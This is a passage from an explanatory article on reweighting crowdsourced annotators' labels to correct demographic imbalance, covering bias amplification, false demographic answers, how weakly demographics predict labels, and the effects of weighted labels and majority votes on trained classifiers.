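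In *An appraisal of common reweighting methods for nonresponse in household surveys*, Nguyen and Zhang examined two large Norwegian surveys. They conclude that a stronger association between the weighting characteristics and the outcome is always useful, but the strongest possible association with nonresponse is not necessarily useful. Whether people responded in the previous round is a very good predictor of whether they respond in the next. For annotators, the nearest equivalent would be the number of labelling jobs someone has already done, which may strongly predict who signs up but not how they judge swearing.

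### How weighting on an irrelevant trait can increase bias

So far the useless characteristic has only cost precision. It can also increase bias, even though it has no effect on how anyone labels.

Suppose half the population has an account on the platform where the developer recruits. Having an account doesn't affect how people judge comments, and strict and lenient people are equally likely to have one. Among people without an account, 5% of the lenient and 15% of the strict would become annotators. Among people with an account, 25% of the lenient and 35% of the strict would. Having an account therefore adds 20 percentage points to the chance of taking part, and being strict adds 10. These rates are far higher than real ones, but dividing them all by 1,000 would not change any of the biases below.

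With 100 people in each of the four groups, the pool looks like this:

| | Lenient annotators | Strict annotators | Share strict | Average label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No account | 5 | 15 | 75% | 60% |
| Account | 25 | 35 | 58% | 53.3% |
| Whole pool | 30 | 50 | 62.5% | 55% |

The population average is 50%, so the bias before weighting is 5 points. Three-quarters of the annotators have an account, compared with half the population. If the developer corrects this imbalance, the two rows count equally and the average becomes 56.7%, which increases the bias to 6.7 points.

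The problem comes from how people joined the pool. Account holders often join whatever their attitude. People without an account seldom join, and those who do are disproportionately strict, because a strict attitude is another reason to join. Annotators without an account are therefore stricter than those with one, although the two groups do not differ in the population. Weighting gives more influence to the annotators without an account, who represent their own stratum least well.

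The bias formula for a single stratum, Covₛ(r, Y) / meanₛ(r), gives the same result. Strictness adds 10 points to participation in both strata, so the covariance between participation and label is 0.01 in each. Mean participation is 0.10 without an account and 0.30 with one, so the biases are 10 points and 3.3 points, and the reweighted bias is their average, 6.7 points. In the unweighted pool, the covariance is also 0.01 and mean participation is 0.20, so the bias is 5 points. The reweighted bias is at least as large as the unweighted bias whenever the effects of strictness and having an account on participation simply add, because the average of 1/x is always at least as large as 1 divided by the average of x.

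The result changes if the effects combine differently:

| Joining, per 100: no account (lenient, strict) | Joining, per 100: account (lenient, strict) | Bias before weighting | Bias after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 15 | 25, 35 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 10, 20 | 20, 40 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 10, 10 | 20, 40 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

In the middle row, strictness doubles the chance of joining, with or without an account. Because the effects of strictness and having an account multiply, two-thirds of the annotators in each stratum are strict, and weighting does not change the bias, as with gender. In the bottom row, strictness affects the chance of joining only among account holders. Weighting then reduces the bias because it gives more influence to annotators without accounts, who are typical of their stratum.

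The row that best matches a real pool depends on how people join it. Effects tend to multiply when joining takes successive steps, such as when people need an account to see the task and their attitude then determines whether they accept it. Effects tend to add when people can join by separate routes. An account holder might take the job from a daily list, while someone else hears about it and signs up because online abuse makes them angry. A developer who advertises in several places may well see a mix of both patterns.

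A developer would probably check whether account holders in the pool label differently from other annotators, because the weights change the average only if they are correlated with the pool's labels. Here the two groups differ by 6.7 points, so the check would mislead the developer into favouring weights that make the estimate worse.

A real difference can even appear reversed in the pool. Suppose account holders are 3 points more likely to say "offensive" than others with the same attitude. In the pool, they would appear to be 3.7 points less likely to say it, and weighting would still increase the bias, from 5.8 points to 6.7. If account holders are the harsher group, weighting on accounts reduces the bias only when the real difference is more than 6.7 points.

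### Bias amplification in studies of treatments

Epidemiologists and economists face this problem too. They often estimate a treatment's effect by comparing people who received it with people who didn't, after adjusting for other differences between the groups. If a hidden trait affects both treatment and outcome, the comparison is biased. Researchers can make that bias worse by adjusting for an instrumental variable, or instrument, which is a trait that affects who gets the treatment but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome.

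*On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (Pearl, 2012) derives the size of the increase for linear models. Adjusting for an instrument multiplies the existing bias by 1 / (1 − c²), where c is the correlation between the instrument and the treatment. A correlation of 0.5 increases the bias by a third, and a correlation of 0.8 nearly triples it. This happens because treatment varies partly with the instrument and partly with the hidden trait, and only the variation from the instrument is harmless. Holding the instrument fixed removes that harmless variation, so the hidden trait accounts for a larger share of what remains.

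Real traits often have some effect on the outcome too, and adjusting for them then removes one bias while amplifying another. Pearl finds that the adjustment helps only if the trait's effect on the outcome is large enough relative to its effect on treatment. The traits that best predict treatment are therefore the riskiest to adjust for. *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020) gives an example in which the adjustment removed a weak source of bias but increased the total bias by about 65%.

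Brookhart, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2006), in *Variable Selection for Propensity Score Models*, simulated studies in which one trait influenced both treatment and outcome and a second influenced only treatment. With 500 people per study, the bias was 0.594 with no adjustment and 0.734 after adjusting for the second trait alone. Both errors were larger than the true effect, which was 0.5, and raising the number of people to 2,500 changed neither noticeably. The second trait was the better predictor of treatment. Given one treated and one untreated person, it identified the treated one 76% of the time, compared with 67% for the first trait, which was causing the bias. An analyst who picked the trait that better predicted treatment would have picked the wrong one. Adding the second trait to an analysis that already included the first raised the variance by more than a third and did not reduce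 the bias.

Yes-or-no traits and outcomes, which are closer to labelling, don't fit a linear model well. *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (Ding, VanderWeele and Robins, 2017) covers that case. It proves that if the instrument and the hidden trait both make treatment more likely, their effects on treatment add, and the hidden trait raises the outcome, then adjusting for the instrument never reduces the bias. This is because, as in the account example, the instrument and the hidden trait become negatively correlated among people who received the treatment. The paper also drew a million sets of probabilities at random, without requiring the effects to add, and adjusting increased the bias in 68% of them. The proportion in real studies may differ, because their probabilities don't come evenly from the whole possible range.

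These results carry over to annotation, with joining the pool standing in for receiving the treatment, except where they depend on data from the untreated. A treatment study has outcomes for those people, but a developer has no labels from people who never joined. When the effects on participation are multiplicative, Ding and colleagues find that adjustment still amplifies bias, because the negative correlation persists among the untreated. An annotator pool has no such second group, so adjustment leaves its bias unchanged. The 68% figure doesn't carry over either.

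Pearl also shows that instruments have no effect on selection bias, but he uses the term narrowly, for bias that arises when treatment and outcome themselves determine who enters the data. His result therefore doesn't rule out the problem for annotators. In the account example, a hidden attitude drives both joining and labelling, which corresponds to the confounding that he shows instruments amplify.

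The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. In Ding and colleagues' reanalysis of a study of education and fertility, adjusting for the instrument moved the estimate only from 1.77 to 1.76. In another example, on class size and reading scores, the estimate moved from 6.00 to 2.97, away from the 8.73 that a separate method gave, though all three figures had large standard errors. Simulations in epidemiology suggest that amplification is usually small compared with an estimate's total error, and that leaving out a common cause is generally the greater danger. This would be a reason to keep a characteristic such as age that predicts annotators' participation, if there is good reason to think it also affects their labels.

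Ding and colleagues suggest running the analysis both with and without a doubtful trait, and not worrying about amplification if the results agree. Developers can do the same with weights, but agreement doesn't rule out other bias. In the gender example, both averages were 6.7 points too high.

### False answers about age or gender

All of this assumes that annotators report their characteristics truthfully. Eckman and colleagues warn that false answers will complicate any attempt to weight labels. They cite Huang and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that some crowdworkers give false demographic information to protect their privacy. They note that misreporting also causes problems in surveys.

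When annotators give false answers about a characteristic, the recorded characteristic predicts their labels less well than the real one. Suppose people over 50 call a comment offensive 70% of the time and younger people 30% of the time. Each group is half the population, but only a third of the annotators are over 50. If everyone reported their age group truthfully, weighting on age would raise the average from 43.3% to the correct 50%. If a fifth of each group claimed to belong to the other but still labeled like people of their real age, weighting would raise the average to only 45.6%, about a third of the correction needed.

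The damage can be worse when people falsely claim to belong to a group that is underrepresented among annotators, because its members receive the largest weights. Suppose a fifth of the population is over 65, but only 4% of annotators say they are, and half of those are lying. Everyone who claims to be over 65 gets a weight of 5, so the liars make up 2% of annotators but carry 10% of the total weight.

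Some annotators invent an age only to protect their privacy, but others may also be careless with the labels. Eckman and colleagues describe acquiescence, the habit some survey respondents have of answering "yes" whatever the question. Suppose that age has no effect on the labels and that honest annotators of every age call 30% of comments offensive, but those who gave a false age call every comment offensive. They raise the average by 1.4 points before weighting and by 7 points after weighting on age, a fivefold increase in bias. If everyone had reported their age truthfully, the age weights would have been useless but harmless.

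Researchers can catch some of these annotators before weighting. Eckman and colleagues mention survey items that tell respondents which answer to choose, such as "Choose yellow below", and suggest that test items with known labels could expose annotators who take shortcuts. Neither check would detect someone who labels carefully but lies about their age.

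## How well do annotators' characteristics predict their annotations?

Weighting on age can move the average label only if age predicts labels. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues measured how well demographic characteristics predict labels in three datasets in which several people judged each item. D3CODE contains online comments judged by annotators from 21 countries, DICES contains conversations with chatbots, and POPQUORN contains Reddit comments. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES.

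These figures compare people who labelled the same item, because a vicious comment gets more "offensive" labels than a mild one whoever the annotators are. For a single comment, explained variation is the variance of the groups' average labels divided by the variance of all the labels. In the running example, two-thirds of the pool is type A, and 30% of type A and 70% of type B say "offensive", so type explains 14.5% of the variation. Group averages also differ by chance, particularly in small groups, so even an irrelevant characteristic such as star sign would seem to explain a little. Wang and colleagues corrected for this.

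They give only the highest figure for each dataset and don't say which characteristic produced it. For D3CODE, that characteristic is probably country or region, which the analysis of the other two datasets did not include.

They also checked how often two annotators agree. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and it changed by at most 3.1 percentage points depending on whether the two annotators came from the same demographic group. However, agreement is not very sensitive to group differences. For two groups of equal size, the difference in agreement is the square of the gap between their label rates, so a gap of 18 points would change agreement by only about 3 points.

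### How far could weighting move the average?

Explained variation sets a limit on what weighting can do. The shift in the average equals the correlation between weights and labels times their two standard deviations. Everyone in a stratum has the same weight, so the weights can follow the labels only through the strata's average labels. Their correlation with the labels therefore can't exceed the square root of explained variation:

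size of shift ≤ √(explained variation) × SD(w) × SD(Y)

The next table applies this to the pool that is two-thirds type A, where the weights are 0.75 and 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.354. It assumes the labels split evenly between "offensive" and "not offensive", so their standard deviation is 0.5.

| Explained variation | Gap between A and B annotators | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2% (highest in D3CODE) | 26 points | 4.4 points |
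| 2.6% (highest in POPQUORN) | 17 points | 2.9 points |
| 1.7% (highest in DICES) | 14 points | 2.3 points |
| 1% | 11 points | 1.8 points |

The shift always reaches the limit with two strata, but with more it falls short unless the strata's weights are a linear function of their average labels. A combination of characteristics can explain more than any one alone, so weighting on several could move the average further. The figure for a dataset is also an average over its items, and some comments will divide people much more than others.

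Group membership can therefore explain a small percentage of the variation even when most people would call the gap between groups large. If 41% of one group and 68% of another found a comment offensive, group membership could explain only 6% of the variation. The rest would be disagreement within the groups.

When one group is scarce among the annotators, a low figure is also weaker evidence that a developer can ignore the characteristic. Suppose A and B people each make up half the population, about half of all labels are "offensive", and the two types differ by 10 points in how often they choose that label. In a pool that is two-thirds A, type explains 0.9% of the variation and weighting moves the average by 1.7 points. In a pool that is 90% A, type explains only 0.4%, but weighting moves the average by 4 points. Type explains less in the second pool because fewer labels come from B annotators,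 but weighting has a larger imbalance to correct.

### Weak predictions of individuals, visible differences between groups

Suppose 15% of type A people and 25% of type B people find a comment offensive, and the two types are equally common. The best guess for a person of either type is "not offensive", which is right 80% of the time overall, so knowing someone's type doesn't improve the guess. Type explains 1.6% of the variation in answers. Yet in a survey of 1,000 people of each type, the 10-point gap would be more than five times its standard error.

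Wang and colleagues explain this with their division of a label into a baseline, a demographic shift and a personal residual. When a model predicts the average label of n annotators, its expected squared error has two parts:

expected squared error = squared error in predicting the systematic part + σ²/n

The systematic part is the baseline plus the demographic shift, and σ² is the variance of the residual, about 0.16 in the example. Each type's average differs from the overall average by 5 points. Squared, that difference is 0.0025, much smaller than the residual variance of a single label. Averaging over 80 people of one type reduces the residual variance to 0.002, and the demographic shift becomes visible.

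The researchers tested this by prompting nine language models and training four. Each model estimated how a broad population would judge an item, then predicted one annotator's label. One version was given only the item, while another was also given the annotator's demographic profile and reasoned about how it might affect the judgement. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the success rates on the two labels, so random guessing would give 50%.

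| | Prompted, no profile | Prompted, with profile | Trained, no profile | Trained, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual labels: balanced accuracy | 58.7% | 58.8% | 58.3% | 56.5% |
| Group averages: squared error | 0.263 | 0.235 | 0.198 | 0.181 |
| Averages over all annotators: squared error | 0.191 | 0.128 | 0.120 | 0.075 |
| Direct estimates of the overall average: squared error | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.037 |

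Profiles improved predictions of the average label but not of individual annotators' labels. Part of the improvement may be an artefact. A model given only the item makes the same yes-or-no prediction for every annotator, so its predicted average is either 0% or 100%. Any version whose predictions vary between annotators has an advantage on averages, even if it assigns the labels to the wrong people. The last row avoids this problem because the models predicted the overall share as a number between 0 and 1. Both the errors and the gains from profiles were smaller there.

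Even the gains in the last row don't show that the models could predict how particular groups judge. Without profiles, the models overestimated agreement. They predicted that 37% of the items would each offend fewer than 10% of people, but only 17% of the items did. With profiles and reasoning, the predicted share fell to 26%. Describing one annotator's background may simply have led the models to predict more disagreement in general. In a test of predicting which groups would react unusually to which items, the best version beat chance by less than 4 percentage points.

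Chatbot ratings show a similar contrast. In June 2026, Prolific, a vendor that recruits people for online studies, analysed its own data from 23,707 people in Britain and the United States, who talked to two anonymous chatbots at a time and compared them. *The State of HUMAINE* reports that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge, but the detailed result behind this figure concerns how much people wrote in optional comments, not which chatbot they chose.

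Prolific also sorted votes by style, such as preferring one chatbot on every count or choosing it despite a weakness. The association between style and demographics was about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V). If both were yes-or-no traits, demographics would explain 0.25% of the variation in style (0.05 squared). However, someone who had voted in a certain style once was 2.7 times as likely to do so again as chance would predict.

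Yet models from DeepSeek and the best model from Qwen ranked three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in Britain. Prolific attributes these differences to small individual preferences that add up over thousands of people. Adjacent chatbots in the middle of the ranking were also nearly tied, so a small change in votes could move a chatbot several places. We therefore can't infer much from a four-place difference about how many percentage points weighting would move a result.

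### Differences that are no longer significant

Many earlier studies tested only whether groups differ significantly. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) presented and analyzed the POPQUORN data. In this dataset, 262 Americans from a sample that matched the population on sex, age and race each rated about 50 comments from 1 ("not offensive at all") to 5 ("very offensive"). Black annotators rated the same comments 0.29 points higher on average than white annotators, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Both differences were highly significant, but men and women did not differ significantly.

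Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, repeated the analysis with one change. They allowed for the fact that some people rate everything high and others rate everything low. The estimated differences barely moved, but their standard errors grew to about three and a half times their original size, and none of the differences remained significant:

| Difference in rating | Original model (standard error) | With individual tendencies (standard error) |
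|---|---|---|
| Black compared with Asian annotators | +0.18 (0.04) | +0.19 (0.16) |
| Hispanic compared with Asian annotators | −0.41 (0.08) | −0.40 (0.28) |
| Ages 25–29 compared with over 65 | −0.30 (0.04) | −0.30 (0.16) |

The original model treated 50 ratings from one person almost as if they came from 50 people. If a few Hispanic annotators happened to be lenient, every comment they rated counted as new evidence that Hispanic annotators are lenient. The new standard errors reflect the number of people instead, as a claim about groups requires. The true difference between Black and Asian annotators could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to +0.5 points. Race may still have an effect, but 262 people are too few to establish one.

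The same thing happened in a study of sexism. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, used English and Spanish tweets, each labelled as sexist or not by six people. In a simple model that ignored who had labelled which tweet, every demographic characteristic, including gender, was highly significant. Gender and age were no longer significant when the researchers accounted for differences between tweets and between individual annotators.

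Ethnicity, education and region were still associated with whether annotators called a tweet sexist. Latino annotators had 0.46 times the odds of white annotators of doing so. If a white annotator had a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, an otherwise similar Latino annotator would have a 32% chance. Annotators with only a high-school education had 0.63 times the odds of those with a bachelor's degree, and annotators in Africa had only 0.06 times the odds of those in Europe. Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of white annotators, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Together, these estimates imply that a Black annotator in Africa would have about 0.3 times the odds of a white annotator in Europe, so weighting on ethnicity without region could be misleading.

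Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that demographics account for about 8% of the variation, but this 8% is what remained after they had accounted for tweets, languages and individual annotators. It matches the fixed amount of random variation that this kind of model assumes, so it doesn't measure the influence of demographics.

Statistical significance depends on the number of annotators, but explained variation and the shift from weighting do not. Suppose again that A and B annotators differ by 10 points in a pool that is two-thirds A. With 90 annotators, that gap could easily be due to chance, but with 9,000 it clearly would not be. In both cases, type explains 0.9% of the variation and weighting moves the average by 1.7 points. With enough annotators, even a difference too small to matter can be significant, while a small pool may not be enough to distinguish an important difference from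 chance.

### Predicting people who are not in the data

Weighting uses a group's annotators to represent people who never annotate. Whether demographics help predict the labels of people a model has not seen is therefore a more relevant test than statistical significance.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran this test on five tasks: rating texts for offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and safety. Their data contained about 147,000 labels from 2,614 people. They trained versions of the language model Llama 3 on the text alone, the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus a number identifying the annotator.

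When the same annotators appeared in the training and test data, demographics improved the predictions somewhat, and each annotator's ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number gave no further improvement. When the test data contained only new annotators, neither demographics nor ID numbers made any real difference.

The researchers suspected that the model had used demographic profiles to identify individuals. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, her profile identifies her. To test this, they compared annotators who had a unique profile with annotators who shared a common one, and found that the gains came mainly from the unique profiles. For common profiles, demographics did not consistently improve predictions.

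Earlier studies also found that annotators' characteristics did little to predict their labels. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), four of the same researchers gave a model extra components for groups of annotators who shared one characteristic, such as an age band. The model predicted labels no better than when annotators were grouped at random. The title refers to the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. Deng and colleagues (2023) examined eight datasets and found that age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the differences between annotators. For annotators who weren't in the training data, adding information about the annotator to the text didn't improve predictions.

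In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) disagree, arguing that the 2023 study failed because it used one characteristic at a time and had few labels per annotator. Their model combines education, politics, age, gender, race, sexuality and other traits. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.725 for hate speech and 0.645 for toxic comments, compared with 0.608 and 0.543 for the best models without demographics.

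These gains are large, but they may have the same explanation as the gains from unique profiles. Zhang and Çöltekin tested on new texts, but most of the annotators were also in the training data: at least 2,262 of 2,263 for hate speech, and at least two-thirds for toxic comments. With so many traits per profile, many annotators were probably identifiable. The comparison also lacked a text-only model trained on individual labels. The text-only model was trained on majority labels, and the competing model had to learn each annotator's habits from about 20 examples. Repeating the experiment with new annotators would settle much of this disagreement.

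An annotator's identifying number can't serve as a weighting characteristic, because nobody outside the pool shares it. But the success of these numbers in predicting annotations does show that people have steady habits that their age, gender, race and education don't capture. Those habits bias the average only if they also affect who becomes an annotator, as the hidden strict attitude did.

The failure to predict new people's labels is more worrying, but it doesn't prove that weighting is useless. Orlikowski and colleagues scored their models on individual labels, and such a score can miss a real difference between groups, as with the comment that offended 15% of one group and 25% of the other. A better test for weighting would be how well the models predict the average label of a group of new people.

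### Attitudes and moral values

Demographic characteristics may be poor substitutes for what people believe. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *Annotators with Attitudes* by asking 641 Americans to rate 15 short posts and then answer questions about their beliefs and background. Five of the posts were hostile to Black people, five were harmless and written in African American English, and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at anyone.

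The next table shows how each trait was related to a person's average offensiveness rating of the five anti-Black posts. The last column is the square of the correlation. For gender and race, the correlation is calculated from the reported difference between groups and the make-up of the sample.

| Trait | Correlation with rating | Explained variation |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | 26% |
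| Belief that hate speech is harmful | +0.45 | 20% |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | 16% |
| Altruism | +0.38 | 14% |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 14% |
| Empathy | +0.29 | 8% |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | 4% |
| Being a woman rather than a man | +0.16 | 2.5% |
| Being Black rather than white | +0.10 | 1% |

Racist beliefs explained about ten times as much of the variation in annotations as gender did. Race explained just 1%, partly because only 13% of participants were Black. With equal numbers of Black and white participants, the same difference between the two groups' annotations would explain about 2%.

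These percentages are not comparable with the 6.2% for D3CODE because they describe averages over five posts. Averaging removes some of the randomness in a person's ratings, which makes any trait look more predictive. If the part of a person's ratings that the trait doesn't explain varied independently from post to post, 26% for the average would correspond to about 7% for a single post. If that part were the same for every post, the single-post figure would also be 26%. The true figure is probably between these. The same reasoning gives a range of 0.5% to 2.5% for gender.

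If labels are evenly split and weights vary as much as 0.75 and 1.5 do in the example, reweighting by racist beliefs could then move the average by at most 4.5 to 9 points, and reweighting by gender could move it by at most 1.3 to 2.8. These ranges apply only to posts like the five in the study, which the researchers chose because they were racist.

A belief may also predict a rating well because the two questions are nearly the same. Someone who denies that racial inequality exists will probably not find a post about it offensive. Participants answered the belief questions after rating the posts, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit their ratings. Both effects would make beliefs look more predictive than they are, but probably not enough to explain a tenfold difference.

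Sap and colleagues ran a second study that was closer to ordinary annotation, with 571 posts, 173 annotators and six ratings per post. They measured each belief with a single question. People with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, so the finding doesn't depend on long questionnaires or on those five posts.

Newer studies offer some evidence that attitudes predict annotations. Maurer and colleagues randomly split the D3CODE annotators into two halves. In each half, they tested each characteristic alone and in combination with other characteristics and with features of the text. The only characteristic that mattered by itself in both halves was the moral value of care, meaning how strongly a person wants to protect others from harm. Age and gender did not pass this test. Orlikowski and colleagues describe a smaller study of sexist content by Jiang and colleagues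 (2024), which also found that attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics.

In a large dataset of toxic comments, Maurer and colleagues found that two attitudes helped predict the annotations in all three subsets they analysed: whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment, and whether they thought it should be removed. But these are opinions about the particular comment, so they are almost a second label, and it is unsurprising that they predict the first.

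Richer personal information doesn't always improve predictions. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) studied a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. A model predicted how a user would answer from comments they had written elsewhere in the forum. The researchers sorted these comments by whether they revealed demographics, attitudes, experiences or relationships.

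None of these types did better than using all of a user's comments unsorted. Five comments on subjects similar to the conflict gave 71.4% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for five random comments. About 70% of all verdicts favoured the person asking, so always predicting that verdict would have been nearly as accurate as using the five similar comments. The sorting was also imprecise, since 25 of 100 checked comments that the software had classed as personal experiences were not clear statements of personal experience.

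Prolific is now asking its participants about their psychology, their decision-making and their attitudes to AI. It expects the answers to help explain how people weigh different qualities and how readily they commit to a choice, but not which chatbot they prefer. It aims only to explain more of the differences than demographics do, which suggests that it doesn't expect attitudes to explain most of them either.

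### Where the differences are larger

Annotators' traits seem to matter most when the content concerns those traits. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Goyal and colleagues in which LGBTQ annotators judged homophobic comments differently from other people. In the POPQUORN data, Maurer and colleagues found no effect of age by itself, but older annotators' ratings rose more than younger annotators' with the number of hateful words in a comment. In D3CODE, women seemed to give higher ratings to comments containing slurs about prostitution.

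The effects of annotators' characteristics can be hard to find because they depend on how the characteristics combine. In a hate speech dataset, neither age nor political ideology had a clear effect alone. But older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Weighting by age alone would mix these two patterns.

Some apparent effects also arise by chance from which annotators labelled which comments. In the same dataset, Hindu annotators seemed to react differently to comments with many misspellings, slang words or foreign characters. Maurer and colleagues traced this to chance, because more Hindu annotators had happened to receive such comments and had tended to rate them as not hateful. When they compared the two halves of the D3CODE annotators, only about half of the effects appeared in both, even though the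 halves had similar demographics and had judged the same comments. A pattern found in one pool of annotators may therefore not hold in another.

Differences between countries may be larger than differences within one. Demographics explained more of the variation in D3CODE than in Wang and colleagues' other two datasets, and region had one of the strongest effects in the study of sexism. There is less evidence for other kinds of task. Demographics explained very little in DICES, where people judged whether chatbot conversations were safe. In Pei and Jurgens's reading comprehension test, annotators with graduate degrees scored 6 points higher out of 100 than those with a high-school education. But those questions have correct answers, so the more educated annotators were more accurate, and matching the population's level of education would not make sense.

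The direction of an effect can depend on the kind of content. In Sap and colleagues' studies, conservative annotators rated anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did, but in the larger set of posts they rated African American English as more offensive. They also took more offence at swearing. A pool with too few conservatives would therefore be harsher than the population on anti-Black posts and more lenient on the other two kinds. In a mixed dataset these errors could cancel out, as they did with the supporters of rival parties.

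## Does correcting the labels also correct the trained model?

Developers usually want a model that can judge new comments, so correcting the average label on old ones is not enough. In the simplest case, a model trained with the annotator weights learns the full correction. It can learn less of the correction when each comment has few labels or when training runs for very long, and collapsing the labels into a majority vote distorts the correction.

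### What a model learns from weighted labels

Most classifiers learn by minimising a loss called cross-entropy. If the model gives a comment the probability q of being offensive, each "offensive" label adds −log(q) to the loss and each "not offensive" label adds −log(1 − q). Let S be the total weight of the comment's "offensive" labels and T the total weight of the others:

weighted loss = −S × log(q) − T × log(1 − q)

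The slope of this loss is −S/q + T/(1 − q), which is zero when q = S/(S + T), so the best prediction is the weighted share of "offensive" labels. For the nine annotators in the running example, S is 5.25 and T is 3.75, so a model flexible enough to fit the comment predicts 58%, compared with 44% without weights. The model also learns any within-stratum bias in the labels.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that training on one randomly drawn label at a time has the same expected loss as training on the share of labels, so the developer doesn't have to calculate the share first.

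Copying each B label once gives S = 7 and T = 5, which is again 58%. But models usually train on small random batches, where copying and weighting differ in how noisy each training step is. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) compares weighting with resampling, which draws examples from each group in its population proportion. By the paper's formulas, if both groups produce gradients of about the same size, weighting makes the average squared step 12.5% larger than resampling does in a pool that is two-thirds A. In one of the paper's examples, a group that made up 60% of the population supplied only 10% of the data, and the same calculation makes the average squared step nearly four times as large with weighting as with resampling. In that example, weighted training drifted away from the best solution, while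 resampled training stayed close to it.

### Majority votes and label shares

Developers often reduce each item's labels to a majority vote before training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent projects that train chatbots on human preferences do this. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the share of people offended by a comment is always 20 points below the population average in type A and 20 points above it in type B, so that the share in the annotator pool is always 6.7 points too low. A comment that offends 55% of the population then appears to offend 48.3%, and one that offends 30% appears to offend 23.3%. With a very large number of annotators, weighting changes the majority label on the first comment to offensive, but on the second it changes only the share.

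With six A and three B annotators per comment, the vote also depends on chance. The table shows what a flexible model would learn from many similar comments of each kind if the developer breaks ties at random.

| Training data | Population share 55% | Population share 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Individual labels, unweighted | 48% | 23% |
| Individual labels, weighted | 55% | 30% |
| Majority votes, unweighted | 45% | 2% |
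| Majority votes, weighted | 63% | 12% |

Weighting the votes raises both predictions, but they are still wrong because the model learns how often a majority of nine annotators finds such a comment offensive, which is more extreme than the share of people who do. A developer who has kept only the majority labels can't weight them, because a majority label doesn't belong to an annotator of either type.

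Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained models on either label shares or majority votes to compare pairs of sentences, rate politeness and classify images. Models trained on label shares made predictions closer to the annotators' labels than models trained on majority votes. KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, was lower by 13% for sentence pairs, 16% for politeness and 32% for images. (The paper gives 32% as the average, but in its detailed results only the images reach that figure.) Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% for sentence pairs and did not change significantly for the other two tasks.

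The gain in accuracy may depend on how ambiguous the items are. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that label shares added 4.0 to 7.1 points of accuracy on a dataset of ambiguous images, more than they added on ordinary handwritten digits. More elaborate methods may not be necessary. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which label shares, or a separate training example for every label, did better than more complex approaches. These comparisons didn't weight annotators by group, so they support keeping individual labels but aren't evidence that weighting them helps.

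### Why accuracy can stay flat while calibration improves

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match the shares of people who would give each label, whereas its accuracy depends only on which side of 50% each prediction falls. In the example, weighting raises every prediction by 6.7 points, but it moves a prediction across 50% only if the comment's population share is between 50% and 56.7%.

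Suppose the population shares are spread evenly between 20% and 80%. An unweighted model then gives the minority's answer on about 11% of comments. Because people are almost evenly split on these comments, the model's agreement with individual people falls by only 0.7 percentage points over the whole dataset, even though every probability is off by 6.7 points. Accuracy measured against the population's majority label would fall by 11 points. If there were no such comments, accuracy wouldn't change. The PAIR simulations fit this pattern, since calibration improved for offensive language while F1 scores barely changed.

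In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) compare training linear classifiers on majority votes with training them on all the labels. The direction of a classifier's coefficients determines which label it chooses, and their size determines how confident it is. Training on majority votes gives the right direction but makes the coefficients too large, by a factor roughly proportional to the square root of the number of labels per item. Training on all the labels gives the right size and a more precise direction if the model describes the labelling process correctly. If it doesn't, majority votes can be more robust.

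That robustness doesn't protect against an unrepresentative pool. Cheng and colleagues assume that all annotators draw the same line between the two labels and differ only in how reliably they apply it. Type A and type B annotators draw the line in different places, so the majority vote depends on how many of each are in the pool.

Calibration matters whenever a developer uses a threshold other than 50%. For example, a forum that hides comments that at least 25% of people find offensive would hide the 30% comment if its model was trained on weighted labels, but leave it up if the model was trained on unweighted ones.

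### Comments that one group never labelled

The calculations so far assume that every comment has labels from both types, but with only a few labels per comment, one type is often missing. If three annotators are drawn at random from a large pool that is one-third type B, the chance that none is type B is (2/3)³, or about 30%. The three labels on such a comment all come from the other type and have the same weight, so weighting can't change the share of them that give each answer.

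The way a developer applies the weights then affects the result. Take many similar comments that each offend 55% of the population, including 35% of A people and 75% of B people:

| B annotators out of three | Share of comments | Expected weighted share "offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 35% |
| 1 | 44% | 55% |
| 2 | 22% | 67% |
| 3 | 4% | 75% |

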